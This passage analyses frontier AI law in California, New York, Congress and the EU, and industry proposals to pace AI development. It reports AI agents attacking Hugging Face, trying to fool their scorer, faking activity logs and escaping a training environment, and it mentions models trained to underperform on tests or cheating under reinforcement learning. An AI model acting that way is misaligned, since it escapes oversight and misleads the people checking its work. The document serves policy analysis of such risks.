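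New York also gained an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules for developers, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This could matter more than the lower fines, because the office can update some requirements without a new law. In California, officials can only recommend changes to which developers the law covers.

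The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature sent it to Newsom with the final versions of the other two.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, or costly modifications of such models | Those that train models with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
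| Testing | Assess each model before release, keep detailed records, have a yearly outside audit | Publish a framework, follow it and summarise the results | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
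| Liability for harm | Attorney General can seek damages | No new rule | No new rule |
| Stopping a release | Ban on unreasonable risk, which courts can enforce | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | No section of its own |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or imminent danger, if the model's training compute cost $1 billion. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

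### Did lobbying weaken the laws?

The evidence that opposition led to cuts is strongest for SB 53, because the legislature's staff attributed the cuts to it. The companies and associations that opposed the bill wanted most of these cuts. But a bill's opponents can also include people with no commercial interest in it, and lobbying is not the only explanation.

Academics influenced the general approach through the experts' report, which encouraged legislators to rely on disclosure. That advice explains much of the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53, but not the later cuts. Legislators dropped the audits although the report emphasised independent evaluation, and raised the revenue threshold although it warned against deciding which developers to cover by their size. The late amendments also reduced the number of people protected as whistleblowers, although the report had suggested that protection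 might need to cover more than violations of the law. Winshell (2025) criticises that last change in particular in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

Start-ups and open-source developers had different concerns, which help to explain why SB 1047 lost its rule on uniform prices and gained a permanent exemption for anyone who spends less than $10 million modifying an existing model. The higher revenue threshold in SB 53 also helps smaller companies. But start-ups gained little from the lower maximum fine for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so pressure for that change more likely came from large developers.

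Newsom's views mattered because he could veto any bill. Wiener told KQED, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that he had worked hard with Newsom on a bill the governor would sign. But Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 fit poorly with his decision to sign SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, and SB 53 does the same, with a revenue threshold added. He seems to have accepted this once SB 53's duties were light. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

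Some objections were valid, and some changes fixed real drafting faults. An early version of SB 1047 would have required developers to specify their tests before a training run that might last months. Anthropic pointed out that the whistleblower duties could apply to a developer's food suppliers, and that one clause might have prevented outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it. The final text still seems to contain a mistake. It counts a modified copy of a model as a "derivative" if the modification cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it leaves out the cheaper modifications that people make most often. A court might have read the clause more sensibly.

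Lobbying probably explains the loss of audits, the lower fines and the narrower definition of an incident in SB 53 better than the alternatives. It only partly explains the veto, which members of Congress and some academics supported. It is much less clear who, if anyone, persuaded Hochul in New York. But her amendment brought New York's law closer to California's, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* suggests. The concessions that opponents won in Sacramento therefore probably weakened New York's law as well.

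Some analysts defend these concessions. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* considers SB 53's limited scope a strength, though it worries that developers will treat the regular risk summaries as a formality. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) sees the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. That would work only if the state receives reports about the incidents that matter.

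### What the laws have required in practice

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first big test came that July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the state also did not require reports of several other incidents in which Anthropic and Meta models broke into outside systems.

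California's *SB 53* (2025) makes most incidents reportable only if they cause death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the July attack caused none of these. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, unless the deception happens during an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to fool its scorer and faked parts of their activity logs. Since the evaluation tested hacking rather than deception, a stricter regulator might have decided that OpenAI had to report the attack.

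Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill required reports when a model did something no user had asked for, or when its controls failed critically, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack fits the first condition well, but OpenAI could have disputed that it increased the risk. A report might also have added little, because OpenAI publicly disclosed its role that month. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk would not have applied, because the ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation. The yearly audits would probably have helped more, because an auditor could have examined OpenAI's test environment and monitoring before the attack.

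"It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, at the August hearing. The state has no systematic way to check compliance, so it depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the July attack, but no fine under SB 53 seems to have followed by early December 2026.

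Developers can also legally weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. While a framework is in force, a large developer has to follow it. This duty could matter in cases like OpenAI's decision to continue some work on Astra in August, although the vague wording of OpenAI's framework would make a violation hard to prove.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have a similar gap. They cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak was told that OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. If that was the reason, the law would probably not have protected those conversations.

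Since the attack, OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53. On the first day of their new session in December, California lawmakers introduced bills on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day California's first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due.

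## How adopted rules are overridden or postponed: Washington and Brussels

Companies that fail to stop a rule can still ask a higher level of government to override it, or the legislature that passed it to postpone it. In the United States, the main way to override state rules is *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose one state makes developers hire an outside auditor every year, and Congress then passes a law that requires only a published safety plan and forbids states to require anything else. Every developer must now publish a plan, but none has to hire an auditor. If Congress forbids state rules without writing its own, developers don't have to do either. Cancelling even one large state's strict law can lower standards across the country.

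### The case for one national standard

The industry argues that 50 different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) similarly argues that a federal framework could help consumers as well as companies, but only if it displaces state law. He cites US experience with other digital technologies, where he says a patchwork of rules proved "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

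The cost of the differences between state laws depends on which laws a company has to follow. States introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, but most bills never pass, and few concern frontier models. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticises proposals in Utah and Washington state to make companion chatbots remind people, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. He says nobody knows whether the reminders work, and that many state laws have no expiry date and no way of finding out whether they work. He also notes that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them the cost of compliance.

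The differences between state AI laws are small for frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan would all make major developers publish similar safety protocols, and New York later moved its law closer to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach. A developer that reported every serious incident within 24 hours would meet both California's deadlines and New York's. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is therefore much stronger for a start-up selling hiring software in 50 states than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

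### The attempts of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have suspended most state laws aimed at AI without replacing them with federal safety rules. Large technology companies lobbied for it, while Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt.

The tax bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule restricts such bills to provisions that affect the budget. The Commerce Committee therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. A state that wanted the money would have to stop regulating AI.

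Many governors and attorneys general, including Republicans, objected to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, but then abandoned it. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, a margin that overstates the opposition because Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost.

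The next month, Colorado postponed its own AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis had signed with misgivings in May 2024. The law covers AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and requires developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses complained that it would be expensive and hard to follow, and Polis asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators met in a special session in August 2025 but could not agree on how to divide responsibility between developers and users, so they moved the start date to 30 June 2026. A delay gives opponents more time to seek changes, and it is much easier to pass than a repeal because legislators don't have to vote against preventing discrimination.

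In November, Republican leaders in the House tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump called for a single federal standard. Members of both parties objected again, and the leaders gave up in early December. The bill's remaining AI provisions concerned how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

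Trump then acted without Congress. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies but not to repeal a state law, so his order of 11 December 2025 put indirect pressure on the states. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for example on the grounds that a law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants, and two regulators were to consider whether federal rules could displace state ones.

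The order singled out Colorado's law, which had not yet taken effect, and suggested that its rules on discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. It did not stop states from adopting laws on frontier AI. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The order may still have discouraged legislators in states that depend more on federal grants from introducing bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

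### Federal safety rules in exchange for state laws

The proposals of 2026 offered something in return for blocking state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

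The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", ArcaMax reported.

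Obernolte and Trahan's next version, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, came much closer to meeting Steinhauser's test. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new Commerce Department official would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*. This private evaluator, licensed by the government, would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

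If the evaluator found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on preliminary findings, and for 90 days at a time after a full finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

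The bill's audits, emergency orders and penalties went well beyond those in California's SB 53. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million. The bill also listed "loss of control" as a reportable incident even if no one was hurt, so OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

In return, states would have lost the power to set their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Unlike the June draft, it gives no end date for the preemption. The regulator could have raised the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but the summary does not mention lowering them. If the federal rules fell behind the technology, only Congress could have fixed most of the gaps.

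In the Senate, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. The senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

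In a letter to the Senate released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) on 16 September, a coalition asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and minimum requirements that states could exceed. The coalition argued that the summer's incidents had shown the limits of voluntary agreements. It seems to have feared that Congress would accept a weak law in its hurry to pass something.

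### A developer asks for binding rules

In June 2026 Anthropic also proposed its own rules. Amodei wrote that the risks were now clear enough to justify going beyond transparency, especially after Claude Mythos Preview showed what frontier models could do in cybersecurity.

Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. A qualified third party would have to test every AI model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were unacceptable. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

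This would demand far more of Anthropic than SB 53 does. A large developer can afford tests more easily than a small one, but Anthropic could lose billions if the power to block a release were used against it.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how it differed from the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards. Bullock warned that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public,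 but not the harm from leaving the model available.

The draft would also have overridden the state frontier laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Encode's Nathan Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

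Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave it a reason to fear giving officials more power. Court review also fits Amodei's June request for protection against arbitrary decisions. But that fear doesn't explain self-certified evaluators, because Amodei had called for private testers that the government authorises and inspects. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Gold (2026) said in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the backlash had put the company on the defensive.

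OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023 but opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The Anthropic draft is another reason to judge developers by the legal text they propose, since general support for regulation commits them to very little.

### Three bills that leave stronger state laws alone

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none of the three would override stronger state laws and calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

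| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Testing | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or public use |
| Standard for models | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
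| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, with emergency orders almost immediately |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, as when OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face. It would also let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

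Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time, so the first standards would apply to systems very different from those legislators had in mind. The emergency orders would have to cover those 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. Maloy wants to leave room for Utah and other states "to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Obernolte, who co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one, although Trahan says they are still talking. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 but will still need Trump's signature and, in the Senate,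 probably some Republican votes. Preemption could easily return in exchange for those votes.

### What the European Union required, and when

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its *high-risk* rules cover AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring and credit, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Separate rules cover *general-purpose AI* models. Providers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of California's threshold), must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

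A *code of practice* explains how developers can meet the general-purpose rules. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write it. About a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment on successive drafts. The largest developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that campaigners had much less access. By the third draft, the experts had moved large-scale discrimination from the risks developers had to assess to an optional list.

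The US government wanted the code dropped, and Bloomberg reported that its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the draft. The experts finished the code in July 2025, more than two months late, and kept a chapter on safety and security that covers loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

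### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a "digital omnibus", a package that changes several laws. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. It was the first formal set of amendments to the act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table combines the original timetable with the dates in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by Slovenia's communications regulator, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

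| Duty | Original start | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, unchanged for new ones |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
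| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems was therefore delayed by 16 months, and the deadline for AI in products by a year. The omnibus also tightened some rules. One of the new bans covers "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office.

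Frontier developers got no such delay for their models. The AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

### Missing standards or lobbying?

The official reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules applied, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A law might require a company to make its system accurate and secure, for example, while a standard specifies what its engineers should measure. The standards were well behind schedule, and Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes companies' concern about facing the August deadline without them. Small companies would have had particular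 trouble working out how to comply without standards.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. The next day, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. Several governments then also called for a delay, and in November France and Germany jointly asked for the high-risk rules to be delayed by a year. Within days, the Commission proposed its own delay.

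The Trump administration pressed for looser rules throughout. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and in November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. Lutnick spoke after the Commission published the omnibus, so his offer can't have caused the proposal, but it may have affected the negotiations that followed.

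The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states rejected that condition and made the latest dates fixed start dates, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines*. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies, but they also give companies the full delay even if the standards are ready a year early. If the standards are late again, the official reason for this postponement could be used to justify another.

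Some politicians also gave a reason unrelated to standards. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the omnibus, presented the changes as a way to get technology companies to stay and keep building in Europe, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*.

The missing standards probably made some delay likely whatever companies did. Lobbying better explains the Commission's change of mind, since the Commission already knew in July that the standards were late. Companies wanted a 24-month delay for both sets of rules but got at most 16 months for one of them. The rules for general-purpose models were not postponed. The companies' complaint about missing standards was weaker there because the code of practice was already finished.

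## Plans to slow all developers together

No law in force in the United States or the European Union limits how fast a developer may improve its models. In 2026, people at the leading companies began asking for ways to set such a limit, provided it also applied to their rivals.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, asks the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its 1,171 signatories all work at frontier AI companies. They include Amodei and Pachocki, as well as the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

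In the statement, the signatories ask for the option to slow down but don't ask anyone to use it yet. They also don't specify what would trigger a slowdown, how large it should be or who would decide. This vagueness probably helped attract signatures, because people who want to slow down now and people who think it may never be necessary could both sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

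Four months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant. He expects governments to attempt it at some point, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September Amodei proposed three steps. The first is for every frontier developer to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

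A company can take only the first step alone. Amodei doesn't want to halt training, but he thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot about what goes wrong from today's models.

Altman and Musk publicly agreed with the call to slow down. Hassabis had already said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). He has also described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

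In November Amodei set out five principles for a US law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
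3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example by making developers wait before a much more capable model can help to build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei also wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. A month earlier, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. The text of a revised bill would be better evidence of how far the company has moved than what Amodei wrote.

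### What the companies have done so far

Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to admit several organisations and give them about as much access as the company's internal risk assessors have. The evaluators would monitor, among other things, how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

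Publishing the evidence behind an outside assessment of an AI developer can be difficult. In an early example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had a high level of access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

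That is a reasonable concern, since publishing faster research methods would defeat the purpose of pacing. But redaction still leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Redaction should be less of a problem for checking a simple limit, because an evaluator could confirm that a company used no more than a tenth of its compute for research without revealing what the research was.

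Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait between training a new frontier model and using it to improve future ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, who cites Reuters. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose numbers Gan used, suggests nine months.

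METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. If models improved steadily at that rate, these waits would leave researchers working with AI that lagged behind the newest model by roughly the amounts in this table.

| Waiting period | Task length the research model can manage, compared with the newest model |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% |
| 60 days | 71% |
| 90 days | 60% |
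| 9 months | 21% |

A 14-day wait therefore barely slows research. Its main benefit is probably to give staff two weeks to test a model before it can work on the code that trains its successor.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice by postponing the training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. It also reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September, when an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI says it did this "at a real competitive cost".

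Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, Parekh reports, after falling below their offering price the week before. This is weak evidence that shareholders won't punish every delay, since it covers only one morning's trading.

### Ways to set a limit

A law or agreement needs something inspectors can measure. The options below come mainly from the AI Futures Project, which would start with a pause and move towards a limit on risk. The option to limit capability includes OpenAI's proposal.

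| Limit | What inspectors measure | How a developer could evade it | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Whether all compute serves customers | Stockpile training data for later | Auditors inside the company |
| Minimum share for customers | Compute used to run models for outsiders | Pay another company to produce training data, or train on customers' conversations | Auditors, helped by whistleblowers |
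| Minimum share for safety | Compute used for published safety research | Present capability research as safety research | Auditors and anyone who reads the results |
| Cap on research compute | Compute used to make models more capable | Relabel research as product development | Auditors, using a shared definition |
| Waiting period | Age of the models that help with AI research | Disguise research as another kind of work | Auditors who can see what the models do |
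| Limit on risk | Estimated chance of a catastrophe | Mislead or pressure the assessors | Several outside assessors |
| Limit on capability | Test scores, or how well a model predicts text | Train the model to underperform, or improve it in ways the measure misses | Testers with access to unreleased models |

A pause would be the quickest plan to introduce. The government would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. Staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and companies could produce data for a burst of training after the pause. The AI Futures Project therefore treats a pause as a stopgap.

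Its next option reserves, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 5% would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 33. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would also help capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute, which would shorten the period to about 28 months.

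This rule would be a drastic change for some companies. Gan's figures imply that one developer devoted at most 27% of its compute spending to serving paying customers.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects contribute to both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from research done with the share of compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to build stronger models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to real models. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

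A cap on research compute needs a definition that companies can't easily get around. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a deliberately broad one because they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss research that speeds up AI. They pay little attention to activities that use little compute, so a researcher who thought of a much more efficient way to train models could still speed up progress.

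A waiting period before a company's researchers can use a new model in their work would have the largest effect when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will happen should find it easy to accept, because they would expect it to slow progress very little. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. Customers would probably get each new model before the company's researchers could use it in their work, whereas researchers usually get it first.

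In principle, the best option is to limit the danger directly. A developer would present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that its plans are safe enough, and outside assessors would estimate the remaining risk. As an example, the AI Futures Project suggests limiting each of three companies to about a 1% chance of catastrophe a month. After 17 months at that limit, the combined chance would be about 40%. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

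A limit on risk would reward developers for choosing a safer but less efficient design, whereas a compute limit would only slow them down. But a risk limit depends on judgements that companies would try to influence and that a government could use to punish a developer it disliked. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives developers reason to take this possibility seriously. A rule about shares of compute is harder to abuse because it applies the same number to everyone.

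### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, a stage called *pretraining*. *Perplexity* measures how well the model predicts the text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*.

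Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published perplexity scores for OpenAI's models and argued that all developers should use the measure for shared safety standards. Developers would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. He acknowledged that publishing the scores helps competitors judge OpenAI's progress.

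Test scores suggest that models are improving faster, which would be a good reason to want a limit soon. OpenAI measured 13 models on a collection of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

On 30 November Altman and Brockman backed the plan, writing that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. They would allow looser limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

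Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a large difference. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

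A limit on perplexity would therefore encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A model that learns by trial and error to get a high score may learn to cheat. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance very quickly once the limit loosened.

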